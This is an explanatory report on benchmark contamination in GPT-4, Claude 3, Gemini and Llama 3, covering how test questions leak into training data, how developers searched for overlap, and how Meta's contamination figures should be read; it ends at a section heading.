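# Benchmark contamination in Llama 3, Claude 3, Gemini and GPT-4: what the evidence shows and what it can be traced to

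## What is being compared, and what counts as contamination?

Benchmark contamination is the presence of test questions, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. The models in this report are large language models, programs trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word, which can then answer questions, summarise documents and write code. Researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and report the share that each model gets right. Most benchmarks are on the public web, where developers also gather much of their training text. A model that was trained on the questions may therefore score well partly from memory.

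This report compares four families of models: OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023), Google's Gemini (from December 2023), Anthropic's Claude 3 (March 2024) and Meta's Llama 3 (from April 2024). Each family includes several models. Claude 3 comes in three sizes, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and Llama 3 ranges from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A finding about one model may not hold for other models in the same family.

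Outsiders can examine Llama far more closely than the other three. Meta lets anyone download its weights (its parameters), so a researcher can run the model privately and see the probability it gives to every word of a test question. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell access to GPT-4, Gemini and Claude but do not release the weights. Ravaut, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models*, call the first kind of access white-box and the second black-box, where a researcher sees only the text the model returns. Some providers also return word probabilities, which is called gray-box access.

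None of the four developers has released the text its models learned from, even where the weights are public. According to Ravaut and colleagues, GPT-4 and Claude 3 came with no information about the make-up of their training sets. However, OpenAI searched GPT-4's training text for questions from common tests and reported the overlap, as Meta did for Llama 3. A few models from other groups are fully open, including Olmo 3, whose training text anyone can search. Some of the firmest knowledge about how test material goes undetected in a corpus comes from such models.

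### The tests

Four benchmarks carry most of the evidence.

| Test | Year | Format | Size | Origin of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 2018 | Multiple choice, usually four options | 2,590 questions, 1,172 of them in the test set | School science exams, grades 3 to 9 |
| BoolQ | 2019 | Yes/no question with a passage to read | About 16,000 questions, 3,200 of them in the test set | Google searches and Wikipedia |
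| MMLU | 2020 | Multiple choice, four options, 57 subjects | 15,908 questions, 14,079 of them in the test set | Practice exams and course questions found free online |
| BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) | 2022 | 23 tasks, multiple choice or a short exact answer | 6,511 questions | Tasks that researchers wrote for a larger collection, BIG-bench |

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) became the main measure of models' general knowledge. For *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) had students collect the questions by hand, many from practice material for exams such as the US medical licensing test. OpenAI's GPT-3 got 43.9 percent right, compared with 25 percent for random guessing and the team's estimate of about 89.8 percent for experts.

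ARC here is the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, from the Allen Institute for AI, not the puzzle test ARC-AGI. In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) ran two simple programs on 7,787 exam questions and put only those that both programs got wrong into the Challenge Set. One program searched a web corpus of 50 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for a sentence stating the question together with one of its answers. The other measured how often the words of the question and of each option appeared near one another. If a question was already in that corpus with its correct answer, the search program would probably have got it right, which would have put the question in the Easy Set. Challenge questions may therefore have started out somewhat less contaminated than ordinary exam questions, but that advantage ended once the dataset went online.

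Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) built *BoolQ* from queries that people had typed into Google, such as whether the UK has ever been hit by a hurricane. They kept a query only if a Wikipedia page appeared among the first five results. Annotators then picked out the passage that answered the query and marked the answer. About 62 percent of the answers are "yes", so a program that always answers "yes" scores about 62 percent.

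BBH has the most varied contents of the four. It is drawn from BIG-bench, which holds 204 tasks from 450 contributors at 132 institutions (Kearns, 2026, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*). According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), BBH's makers discarded tasks with too few examples, tasks without a human score for comparison, and tasks on which the best reported model already beat the average human rater. The remaining tasks range from spotting sarcasm to working out the truth value of expressions such as "(not True) or False". These true-or-false expressions follow a template, so a corpus can contain near copies of them even if nobody copied the test.

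Five further tests come up often enough to need a line each.

- GSM8K is a set of 8,500 grade-school maths word problems, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*.
- MATH, from *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions.
- HumanEval, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), has 164 hand-written programming problems, and a solution counts only if it passes the attached checks.
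- DROP asks 96,000 questions that require counting, sorting or adding up facts from a paragraph; Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) describe it in *DROP*.
- HellaSwag offers 70,000 short scenes, from video captions and WikiHow articles, each with one real ending and machine-written wrong ones, as Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) explain in *HellaSwag*.

These tests no longer separate the best models. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi et al., 2025) notes that by early 2025 the leading models scored above 90 percent on BBH and developers had dropped it from their reports. Memorisation may explain such scores, but so may real progress or shortcuts. For example, the paper points out that in the BBH task on geometric shapes, a drawing with three line commands is always a triangle. A public leaderboard that had ranked 4,576 open models, partly on BBH, closed in March 2025 because its organisers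 considered its tests obsolete.

The old scores still matter because the capability claims of 2023 and 2024 relied on them. Developers launched all four model families with tables of these scores, and a lead of a few points served as evidence that one model had overtaken another. Ravaut and colleagues reckon that a few points on a popular test could be worth tens of millions of dollars to a company.

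Newer public tests face the same problem, perhaps sooner. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas et al., 2026) describes how new benchmarks spread quickly into code repositories, forums and derived datasets. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions are more likely to appear word for word in training data, while hard ones written by specialists circulate less, so most of a partly leaked test's remaining value lies in its hardest questions. That seems plausible for expert-written tests but fits MMLU less well, since even its professional-level questions came from the open web.

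### In the data, in memory, in the score

Discussions of contamination often run three claims together: that a test item was in the training data, that the model memorised it, and that the score rose because of it. Each can hold without the next. Take an invented item in the style of ARC:

> Why does a sealed bag of crisps swell as a bus carries it up a mountain road? (A) The air outside presses on the bag less. (B) The crisps give off gas. (C) The bag loses weight. (D) The air inside turns to steam.

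Suppose a school posts a worksheet containing this question online, and a developer's web crawler collects the page. The question is now contaminated, because contamination means only that an item is in the training data. The model is trained on the page once, among trillions of words. Given the first half of the question, it cannot supply the rest, and it assigns the original wording no higher probability than a fresh paraphrase, so nothing suggests that it memorised the question.

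Now suppose forty revision sites copy the worksheet, and the model can complete the question word for word, including the options. It has memorised the text, but its score may not improve. It may have learned from physics pages that air pressure falls with height, in which case it would have chosen A anyway. Or the crawler may have missed the page with the answer key, so the memorised text doesn't include the answer.

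The score rises only if the model would otherwise have picked C and picks A because it met the item in training. Score inflation is thus a comparison with a model that does not exist:

inflation = score of the actual model − score of the same model trained without the test items

Contamination, memorisation and inflation can differ greatly in size, so the share of a test that is contaminated is a poor guide to how much the score is inflated. Suppose 300 of a test's 1,000 questions were in the training data, and the model memorised 100 of them. It would have answered 80 of those 100 correctly anyway, and it gets the other 20 right only because it memorised them. Contamination is then 30 percent, memorisation is 10 percent, and inflation is 2 percentage points.

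Real models can also memorise test items without scoring much better on them. Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, trained versions of BERT, a small early language model, on Wikipedia mixed with labelled test items from a film-review task, and kept a matching set of items out of the training data. They measured memorisation by having the model fill in the hidden label, and exploitation by comparing its later task scores on the included and held-back items. In one run, memorisation reached 15 percent while exploitation stayed below 1 percent.

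A model can also score higher from having seen a test item in training, even if it cannot recite the item's label on request. When Magar and Schwartz placed the test items early in training, the score gain reached 17 percent and was larger than the memorisation their probe detected. Their models were small and their training runs short, so the percentages do not carry over to GPT-4 or Llama 3, but the distinction between the three claims still applies to them.

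Outside researchers can't retrain GPT-4 without MMLU, so they look for indirect tests for contamination. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares how models do on each original question and on a paraphrase that needs the same skill. A model that has the skill should do equally well on both, while one that relies on the published wording should do better on the original.

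### With the answer or without it

A leaked question is worth much more with its answer attached. Ravaut and colleagues write a test item as a pair (x, y), with x the input and y the correct label, and separate input contamination, where only x was in the training data, from contamination with both. The second kind is label contamination. *DCR* (2025) puts the distinction formally. There is input contamination if some training text d and some test item b satisfy

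Sim(d, b) ≥ θ

where Sim is a measure of similarity and θ a threshold. Label contamination requires in addition that the label beside d is the same as the label of b. Everything depends on how an investigator chooses Sim and θ, and two careful people can choose differently.

BoolQ is a clear example of a benchmark whose inputs can appear in training data without their labels. Its passages come from Wikipedia, which nearly every developer uses for training, so a model has very likely been trained on many of them. But the test gives the model the passage anyway, and the "yes" or "no" answers came from annotators and were never on the Wikipedia pages. Counting only matched text would therefore make BoolQ look much more compromised than it is.

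MMLU was in a similar position at first. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that most of their questions came from PDFs or websites that kept the answers on separate pages. They also checked GPT-3 for memorisation, reasoning that it should assign memorised questions unusually high probability and answer them correctly. Across the 57 subjects, GPT-3 tended to be less accurate where it assigned the questions higher probability (a correlation of −0.43 without worked examples in the prompt), and they concluded that it had not memorised the exact questions. Averages over whole subjects can hide scattered cases of memorisation, and GPT-3 predates the benchmark's release. The released files paired every question with its answer, so later web crawls could collect both together.

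### Reworded copies and source documents

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, propose counting text as direct contamination if keeping the benchmark private would have kept that text out of the corpus, even if the item has been paraphrased, translated or reformatted. If the corpus holds only the item's source material, they call it derivative contamination, which a private test set does not prevent. BoolQ is a borderline case because its Wikipedia passage is both the source document and part of the item. *Excess Separability* (2026) adds later discussion of the benchmark as another form of contamination, and notes that the forms raise scores by different mechanisms and to different degrees.

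The usual search for contamination looks for matching runs of words, so it can miss reworded benchmark items. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search tool that also accepts near matches, and lists 36 benchmark items that were flagged only when near matches were allowed. Manual checks confirmed several of these as contamination in meaning, though not in wording. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found that duplicates of this kind were widespread in Olmo 3's training data, although Olmo's developers had worked hard to filter them out.

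It is less clear whether reworded copies help a model. In the controlled experiments of *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, they raised accuracy on MuSR, a test of reasoning over short stories, by up to 22 percentage points, while accuracy on a control test stayed flat. But in *Hubble* (2025), a project that deliberately planted test items in training text, a model that had seen paraphrases of MMLU questions still failed to answer them. Exact copies did have an effect in *Hubble*, and a single copy raised accuracy on HellaSwag. Paraphrases therefore belong in the definition of contamination, but they may not inflate a score as exact copies do.

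### How a test gets into the training data

The web crawl is the obvious route for contamination, and it often picks up questions before anyone has put them in a benchmark. MMLU's questions came from free websites. Many of the problems in MATH are on a public forum for competition mathematics, as *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022) points out, and forum users tend to post solutions.

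Code repositories are a second route. Benchmark makers usually publish their files there, including the labels, though some add a canary string, a unique code that lets developers filter the files out. Repositories can also hold solutions to programming problems. HumanEval's problems were written by hand because GitHub, the largest repository site, already held solutions to existing ones. The HumanEval paper reports more than ten public repositories with solutions to problems from a single contest site, Codeforces.

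Test items can also enter the training data after the main training run, when developers fine-tune a model on smaller sets of questions and answers. People who assemble these sets borrow from one another, so a test question can pass through several collections and lose the label showing which benchmark it came from. Some benchmarks also include official training questions, and MATH has 7,500 of them. Training on those is legitimate and not contamination, although it makes a model familiar with the style of the test.

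The last route is synthetic data, text that one model writes to train another. If the first model has memorised a test item, it can reproduce the item, or a reworded version, in material that looks new. Al-Lawati and colleagues warn that even benchmarks with restricted access can leak this way.

In newer tests that let a model browse the web or search files, the model can also find the answer while taking the test. Angulo and colleagues call this acquired contamination. It happens during a particular test run and leaves no trace in the training data, so it is separate from the leaks described here.

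Copies of a test accumulate over time, making contamination more likely through every training route. This complicates comparisons between model families, because newer models have more exposure to the test but also tend to be more capable. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* singles out this problem. Llama 3 came out a year after GPT-4, so its training data could have included more copies of MMLU even if Meta had filtered its data as carefully as OpenAI.

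## What have the developers disclosed?

Outsiders must rely on what a company publishes to judge how carefully it kept test questions out of its training data. OpenAI searched GPT-4's training text for test questions and published the results. Google describes how it filtered Gemini's training text but not how much contamination it found. Anthropic wrote almost nothing about contamination for Claude 3, though it has written much more since.

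### OpenAI's search for 50-character matches

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withholds nearly everything about the training set, citing competition and safety, but it does describe how the company searched for test items. OpenAI removed spaces and symbols from both the test items and the training text, leaving only letters and digits. From each item it picked three stretches of 50 characters at random, or used the whole item if it was shorter. If any of these appeared in the training text, OpenAI counted the item as contaminated. It then discarded the contaminated items and scored GPT-4 on the remaining clean subset.

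The search ignored the answers, and sometimes the multiple-choice options too, so it cannot tell input contamination from label contamination.

It can also miss items, especially short ones. The question about the bag of crisps from the previous section is 60 characters long without its options, spaces and punctuation, and every 50-character stretch of it contains the word "crisps". If a worksheet had "chips" instead, none of the three stretches would match. A one-word change matters less in a long item, where most stretches do not include the changed word.

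OpenAI reported these results for its academic benchmarks (WinoGrande is a test of working out what a pronoun refers to):

| Test | Share flagged | GPT-4's full score | Score on the clean subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | about 0.6% | 86.4% | not given |
| WinoGrande | about 0.9% | 87.5% | not given |
| GSM8K | about 1% | 92.0% | not given |
| ARC-Challenge | about 3.4% | 96.3% | not given |
| DROP | about 21% | 82.5 (on a sample) | 82.8 |
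| HumanEval | 25% | 67.0% | 65.6% |
| HellaSwag | not checked | 95.3% | not given |

The original table lists ARC as "AI2", but the score beside it is GPT-4's score on the Challenge Set. Except for HumanEval, the shares are estimates from 1,000 randomly chosen items. The MMLU figure is therefore based on about six matches, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.3 percent, or roughly 30 to 180 of the 14,079 test questions.

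The flagged questions could account for very little of GPT-4's MMLU score. If GPT-4 answered all of them correctly from memory alone, its scores would be inflated by about 0.6 percentage points on MMLU and 3.4 on ARC-Challenge. Questions that the search missed are a larger source of uncertainty.

The search flagged the highest share of problems in HumanEval, about 41 of 164. Dropping them lowers GPT-4's score by 1.4 points, which implies that it solved about 71 percent of the flagged problems and 66 percent of the others, a gap of two or three problems. On DROP, GPT-4 did slightly better without the flagged items. DROP's paragraphs come from Wikipedia, so the search probably matched passages rather than questions, as one would expect with BoolQ.

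For HellaSwag, OpenAI tested GPT-4 on questions that the benchmark's makers keep private, so it could not search its training data for them. GPT-4 scored 95.3 percent on these and 95.6 percent on the public validation questions, which OpenAI had filtered out of its training data. OpenAI therefore filtered for at least one benchmark, but the report does not list the benchmarks OpenAI filtered for.

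### Why some exams looked heavily contaminated

OpenAI ran the same search on the professional and school exams featured in GPT-4's launch. The share of questions flagged ranged from none to all, depending on the exam. For each exam, OpenAI reported the lower of two scores, one with the flagged questions and one without them.

On the LSAT, the US law school admission test, the search flagged 39 of 100 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 got 64 percent of those right and 84 percent of the others, the reverse of what memorisation would produce. Stock wording may be part of the reason. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of test text that also appears in The Pile, a public training corpus, including the standard LSAT opening "Which one of the following could be a complete and accurate list". Without spaces, this opening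 has 53 characters, enough to produce a match with any other LSAT question that uses it.

OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect on the exam results, because the differences were mostly small and went in both directions. That is fair for exams with few flagged questions, but the comparison is unreliable for exams with many. In the multiple-choice part of AP English Literature, a US school exam, the search flagged 45 of 55 questions. GPT-4 answered 34 of those and 6 of the remaining 10 correctly, but ten questions are too few to show whether memory helped. For three sets of essay questions, the search flagged every question, so there were no clean ones to compare.

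### The BIG-bench leak

While checking for contamination, OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally been included in GPT-4's training set, and it left the benchmark out of its results. It disclosed this in a single footnote that does not name the tasks involved. BBH consists of 23 BIG-bench tasks, so some of them may have been in the training set, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell.

BIG-bench carries a canary string meant to prevent contamination. Zhang and colleagues point out that copies of a task can circulate without the string and that people can easily remove it. So either OpenAI did not filter on the string or the copies it collected lacked it. OpenAI does not say which in its footnote.

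Google published a BBH score for GPT-4 anyway, 83.1 percent, when it launched Gemini. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) repeats that score beside 83.6 percent for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 86.8 percent for Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic's table cites the source of GPT-4's score but has no note about the leak. If the leak inflated that score, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Claude 3 Opus both led GPT-4 by more than the table shows.

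### Deliberate training on GSM8K and MATH questions

OpenAI also deliberately mixed some of the official training questions for GSM8K and MATH into GPT-4's pre-training data to improve its mathematics. They made up a tiny fraction of the data. OpenAI held some of the training questions back, so any particular one may or may not have been included.

This changes what GPT-4's score of 92.0 percent on GSM8K means, although it is not contamination. Most models in such comparisons get a few worked examples in the prompt and no training specific to the benchmark. OpenAI recommends interpreting GPT-4's result as somewhere between the result of such a model and that of a model tuned for the benchmark.

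### The data OpenAI did not search

OpenAI's search for test questions in GPT-4's training data covered only the pre-training text. After pre-training, OpenAI fine-tuned the model on a much smaller dataset, using human ratings of its answers. It did not check this dataset, reasoning that any particular test question was unlikely to be in it.

The omission affects the exams, most of which OpenAI gave to the fine-tuned model, and most later studies of GPT-4, since the fine-tuned model is the one OpenAI sells. It does not affect the benchmark scores in the table above, because OpenAI ran those tests on the base model, before fine-tuning. On the multiple-choice parts of the exams, the base model averaged 73.7 percent and the fine-tuned model 74.0 percent. This is some indirect evidence that the fine-tuning data did not hold many of those questions with their answers, since the fine-tuned model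 should then have scored clearly higher.

### Anthropic, from Claude 3 to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic trained Claude 3 on public internet text up to August 2023, non-public data from third parties, material from labelling services and paid contractors, and data it generated itself. In the model card, Anthropic says it used "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". Deduplication removes repeated documents, so it reduces the number of copies of a leaked question but normally leaves one. Classification sorts documents into categories, and the description does not link it to benchmarks.

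Zhang and colleagues note that people who evaluate a model through its developer's interface send the test questions to the developer, which might store them and train on them. Anthropic states in the card that it trained no Claude 3 model on prompts or outputs from its users or customers, which rules out this route for contamination.

The card's main results table has scores for MMLU, BBH and ARC-Challenge, but no overlap figure for any of them. Zhang and colleagues read each developer's documents and searched them for terms such as "contamination" and "overlap". They recorded no overlap analysis for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model in mid-2024.

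Anthropic reported that Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by only 0.4 percentage points on MMLU and 0.1 on ARC-Challenge. ARC-Challenge has 1,172 questions, so 0.1 points is about one question, while the share OpenAI flagged for contamination for GPT-4 corresponds to about 40. Without a contamination figure for Claude, the two scores do not show which model was better at school science.

By 2026 Anthropic was publishing much more. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, has a section on contamination, and two outside summaries of the card, *Section 6* and *SWE-bench*, describe what the company did. The main subject is SWE-bench, a test built from open-source software projects. The model has to write a patch, a code change that fixes a reported problem. The original patches are in public repositories, so a model may have trained on them.

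Anthropic had a Claude model read each patch that Mythos Preview wrote and estimate, from 0 to 1, how likely it was to be memorised. Word-for-word copying of code and distinctive comments raised the estimate, while overlap that any competent programmer would produce did not. A second check used fixed rules instead of a model's judgement. Anthropic then filtered out suspect patches at cut-offs ranging from lenient to strict. Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead at every cut-off on all three variants of the test.

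OpenAI looked for test items in the training data, whereas Anthropic looked for signs of memorisation in the model's answers, which bears more directly on whether a score is inflated. But Anthropic's method would miss a model that had learned a fix from a public discussion and then written it in its own way. Its main check also relies on one Claude model to judge another's work.

Anthropic used other methods for two benchmarks with images. It wrote new variants of CharXiv's questions about charts, and every model it tested scored slightly higher on the variants than on the originals. For MMMU-Pro, it could not write equivalent variants or estimate the effect of contamination, so it published no score, much as OpenAI had done with BIG-bench. These disclosures concern newer benchmarks, and Anthropic's disclosures still include nothing about contamination in Claude 3's scores on MMLU, BBH and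 ARC-Challenge.

### Google's filters for Gemini

Google's *Gemini* (2023), the report on Gemini 1.0, describes two precautions. Before training, the company searched its corpus for evaluation data and removed what it found. After training, it ran what it calls an extensive analysis of leaked data and found "some minor issues", so it withheld some results, including those for LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. Since Google still found leaked data after training, the first search evidently missed some test material.

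Readers cannot properly evaluate this account because Google does not say how close a match had to be, how much text it removed, or what the minor issues were. Google did recognise that public tests were fragile, partly because a small amount of extra training on related web pages had raised Gemini's HellaSwag score. It added tests that were less likely to have leaked, such as recent mathematics competitions and Natural2Code, an internal set of programming problems that it wrote without using web sources.

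Google's most prominent claim for Gemini Ultra was that it was the first model to beat human experts on MMLU, with 90.04 percent against an estimated 89.8 percent. The margin is about 34 of the 14,079 test questions. The 0.6 percent flagged as contaminated for GPT-4 would be about 84 questions, and Google gave no comparable number for Gemini. Contamination could have erased the margin, but so could a different prompting method. Gemini Ultra scored 90.04 percent with a procedure in which it worked through each question many times. Anthropic's table lists the same model at 83.7 percent with the usual prompt of five worked examples.

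Google filtered its data for Gemini 1.5 using n-gram matching, which searches for shared runs of words or tokens. Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro no credit for disclosure because Google had published too little about its method.

Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) adds two more kinds of filter to catch reworded copies of test items, which n-gram matching misses. One removes text that is similar in meaning to a test item, and the other uses a model to identify such text. They are an improvement in principle, but Google describes them in one sentence and gives no thresholds or count of what they removed. As with Olmo 3, many reworded items may have survived the filtering.

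In the same passage, Google acknowledges that test material can leak into post-training as well as pre-training. In response, it reports scores on tests it keeps private, such as HiddenMath. Scores on the hard version of that test rose from 44.3 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 80.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so leaked public questions cannot explain all of the improvement in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues note that with private tests, outsiders have to trust one organisation's account of whether the test is any good. Google's main results for Gemini 2.5 include MMLU only in a short multilingual version and omit the other three main tests.

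Post-training also makes a model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data supposedly ends, less reliable as evidence against contamination. Evaluators often treat any later test as clean, but *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) argues that a cutoff usually describes only the pre-training data and that developers may add newer material afterwards. On that view, a test is safe only if it appeared after the model's release. The paper tested a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with the theory exam of the International Physics Olympiad, held in July 2025. Google gives the model's cutoff as January 2025 but released the model in February 2026. There is no evidence that Google trained on the exam, but the cutoff date does not rule it out.

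### How the four compare with other developers

Zhang and colleagues at Stanford University surveyed the leading models of 30 developers, using benchmark results published before September 2024. A model scored 1 if its developer had released the training data or had published overlap figures with a clear enough description of the method. Otherwise it scored 0, and the team invited the developer to respond.

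The survey gave nine models a score of 1, four for open data and five for published analysis. Its table gives the other 21 a score of 0, although its text puts that group at 23. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 scored 1, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0. The standard for scoring 1 was low because the survey did not judge the quality of a developer's method.

Google would have needed to publish only a little more to score 1, as Apple did. Both companies filtered test items out before training, but Apple also published its filtering rule and, after a request from the Stanford team, named the 12 tests it filtered for, including MMLU and ARC-Challenge. The rule was to drop documents that shared a run of 4 to 13 tokens with a test item, unless the run appeared 1,000 times or more. Alibaba went further than OpenAI by scoring its Qwen2 model on a clean subset that excluded items matching either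 the pre-training or the post-training data.

The survey argues that missing overlap figures allow unfounded claims to spread, but its two examples from the model families compared here are both weaker than it suggests.

OpenAI reported no contamination for GPT-4 on Codeforces, a programming contest site, but an outside test found that GPT-4 solved all ten problems in a set from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. OpenAI's own result came from ten recent contests, so memorised older problems had not helped that score. GPT-4 earned a rating of 392, below the fifth percentile of human contestants, though Zhang and colleagues mistakenly describe the result as state of the art. The outside test is still good evidence that GPT-4 did far better on old problems than its general ability would predict.

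The other example concerns capture-the-flag, a type of hacking exercise in which the solver must find a hidden code. Anthropic reported a breakthrough on these exercises in 2025. The research lab Transluce found that Claude 3.5 sometimes produced the answers to broken exercises from memory. Zhang and colleagues conclude that overlap contributed significantly to the breakthrough, but Transluce's finding shows only that memorisation occurred, not how much of the improvement it explains.

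Several of the same researchers also produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which assesses more broadly how openly developers document their models. Zhang and colleagues credit the index with making developers more open and hope for a similar effect on overlap reporting. Citing its 2024 edition, they point out that public reports often don't distinguish between the stages of training. OpenAI left this gap when it searched only the pre-training text.

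They also proposed a way to make the figures comparable without developers having to release their training data. Outside researchers would publish a set of tests and a search program, and each developer would run the program on its own data and return the match statistics for each item. The researchers would then combine these statistics and publish a figure for each test. Writer, a smaller developer, ran the program and published its results. Meta and Cohere showed interest, but few companies adopted the scheme. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of incentives.

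The overlap figures are hard to compare because the developers used different procedures. Meta's analysis for Llama 3.1 counts matching runs of eight tokens, with a separate threshold for each test, while OpenAI looked for any one of three 50-character stretches. OpenAI has overlap figures for MMLU and ARC-Challenge, and Meta has them for BBH and BoolQ, so none of the four main tests has figures from more than one developer. In the table below, a dash means the developer's account of its data and results includes no overlap figure for that test.

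| Models | MMLU | BBH | ARC-Challenge | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | about 0.6% | — (parts of BIG-bench in the training set; no score reported) | about 3.4% | — |
| Claude 3 | — | — | — | — |
| Gemini 1.0 to 2.5 | — | — | — | — |
| Llama 3.1 | — | figure published | — | figure published |

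## What does Meta's overlap table for Llama 3 show?

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) contains the most detailed contamination figures published by any of the four developers. Its contamination table lists 21 benchmarks and has estimates of the effect on scores for 15 of them. The estimates are for the base models of the Llama 3.1 release of July 2024, before post-training. For the largest model, the estimated effect on BBH is 41 percentage points. How much of that is score inflation depends on how Meta decided that a question was contaminated and on what kind of questions were left over.

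### How the rule flags a question

Meta largely followed a five-step method from *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024), by Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta.

1. Split a test item into tokens and search the pre-training corpus for every run of eight consecutive tokens in it (every 8-gram). A single occurrence anywhere in the corpus counts as a match.
2. Work out what share of the item's tokens lie inside a matching run.
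3. Flag the item as contaminated if that share reaches a threshold.
4. Score the model on all the items and on the clean subset, and take the difference.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with other thresholds, and keep the one with the largest statistically significant difference across the three model sizes. Each benchmark gets its own threshold.

An item can reach the threshold even if nobody posted it online. The invented question about the bag of crisps has 17 words without its options. If a travel blog contained the phrase "as a bus carries it up a mountain road", nine of the 17 words, or 53 percent, would lie in matching runs, counting each word as one token. A threshold of 50 percent would then flag the question, even though the blog page had nothing to do with crisps or air pressure.

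The matching runs can also come from several unrelated documents, and stock phrases in templated questions push the share up when all matches are counted. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the longest match in each item. Meta counted all the matches. It also did not report the thresholds it chose, although Singh and colleagues advise developers to do so.

### What the estimated performance gain measures

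The difference in step 4 is the estimated performance gain:

gain = score on the whole test − score on the clean subset

If f is the flagged share of the test, the whole score is f × (flagged score) + (1 − f) × (clean score). Substituting this into the first formula gives

gain = f × (flagged score − clean score)

The gain is the difference in accuracy between flagged and clean questions, multiplied by the share of questions flagged. It equals score inflation only if a model that had seen neither group would be equally accurate on both.

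Choosing the threshold by the size of the gain pushes the reported figure up. Suppose contamination had no effect on some test. Each threshold would still leave a slightly different clean subset, and the model would do better on some subsets than on others by chance, so the gains might range from −2 to +2 points. Picking the largest would give a figure near +2. Requiring statistical significance removes many such flukes, but it doesn't remove real differences in difficulty. If questions with common wording happen to be easier, some threshold will separate the easy questions from the hard ones, and the procedure will tend to select that threshold.

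There is a sensible reason for doing it this way. A very low threshold flags many questions because of harmless matches, which dilutes the difference and can hide a real effect. Singh and colleagues think this is one reason why earlier developers so often reported that contamination made no difference. Their own way of choosing a threshold is more cautious than taking the largest gain. They maximise

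z = gain ÷ (σ / √N)

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores on individual questions and N is the number of clean questions. A small clean subset makes z smaller, so the formula penalises thresholds that flag almost everything. Meta mentions only the largest significant gain.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge three limits of their method. It treats matches that did not help the model as false alarms, so it cannot show that contamination was present but had no effect. It may also favour rules that only pick out easy questions. When a rule flags nearly the whole test, as happened with BBH and BoolQ, the method cannot show whether the flags are right, and someone has to inspect the matches by hand.

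### The figures

These are the rows that matter most here, with gains in percentage points.

| Test | Share flagged | Gain, 8B | Gain, 70B | Gain, 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC (questions about a Wikipedia passage) | 99% | 2.4 | 11.0 | 6.4 |
| BoolQ | 96% | 4.0 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| BBH | 95% | 26.0 | 36.0 | 41.0 |
| HellaSwag | 85% | 14.8 | 14.8 | 14.3 |
| WorldSense (generated puzzles about arrangements) | 73% | −3.1 | −0.4 | 3.9 |
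| PiQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 55% | 8.5 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| Natural Questions (real Google queries) | 52% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K | 41% | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| MATH | 1% | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| MMLU | no estimate | – | – | – |
| ARC-Challenge | not listed | – | – | – |

MMLU has no estimate because the rule flagged nearly every question even at high thresholds, which left too few clean ones for a comparison. HumanEval had the same problem. Llama 3's corpus did not necessarily contain nearly all of MMLU, since eight tokens is a short phrase, and OpenAI's search with longer strings flagged about 0.6 percent of MMLU for GPT-4. Meta suggests that these tests may need another detection method. One candidate is the longest-match rule, which gave Singh and colleagues significant MMLU estimates for all seven of the older models they studied.

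Meta includes ARC-Challenge among its standard tests and reports 96.1 percent for the 405B base model, but the overlap table has no row for it, and Meta gives no reason in the text.

The table covers only the pre-training text. Meta removed post-training data that exactly matched its benchmark prompts, but exact matching misses reworded copies, and Meta does not say how much it removed.

The most reliable rows are for benchmarks with many flagged and many clean questions. In Natural Questions, for example, the rule flagged about half the questions, and the 405B model was only about 1.5 points more accurate on those than on the clean ones. There was hardly any gain on GSM8K either.

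The rows above 90 percent are much less reliable and can be very misleading, as QuAC shows. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar analysis that OpenAI ran on GPT-3. OpenAI's rule also flagged 99 percent of QuAC, leaving 38 clean questions out of 7,353. GPT-3 scored about 10 points higher on those 38 than on the whole test, so its gain was −9.8, whereas the Llama 3 models have gains of 2.4 to 11.0.

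### Why 41 points on BBH need not be inflation

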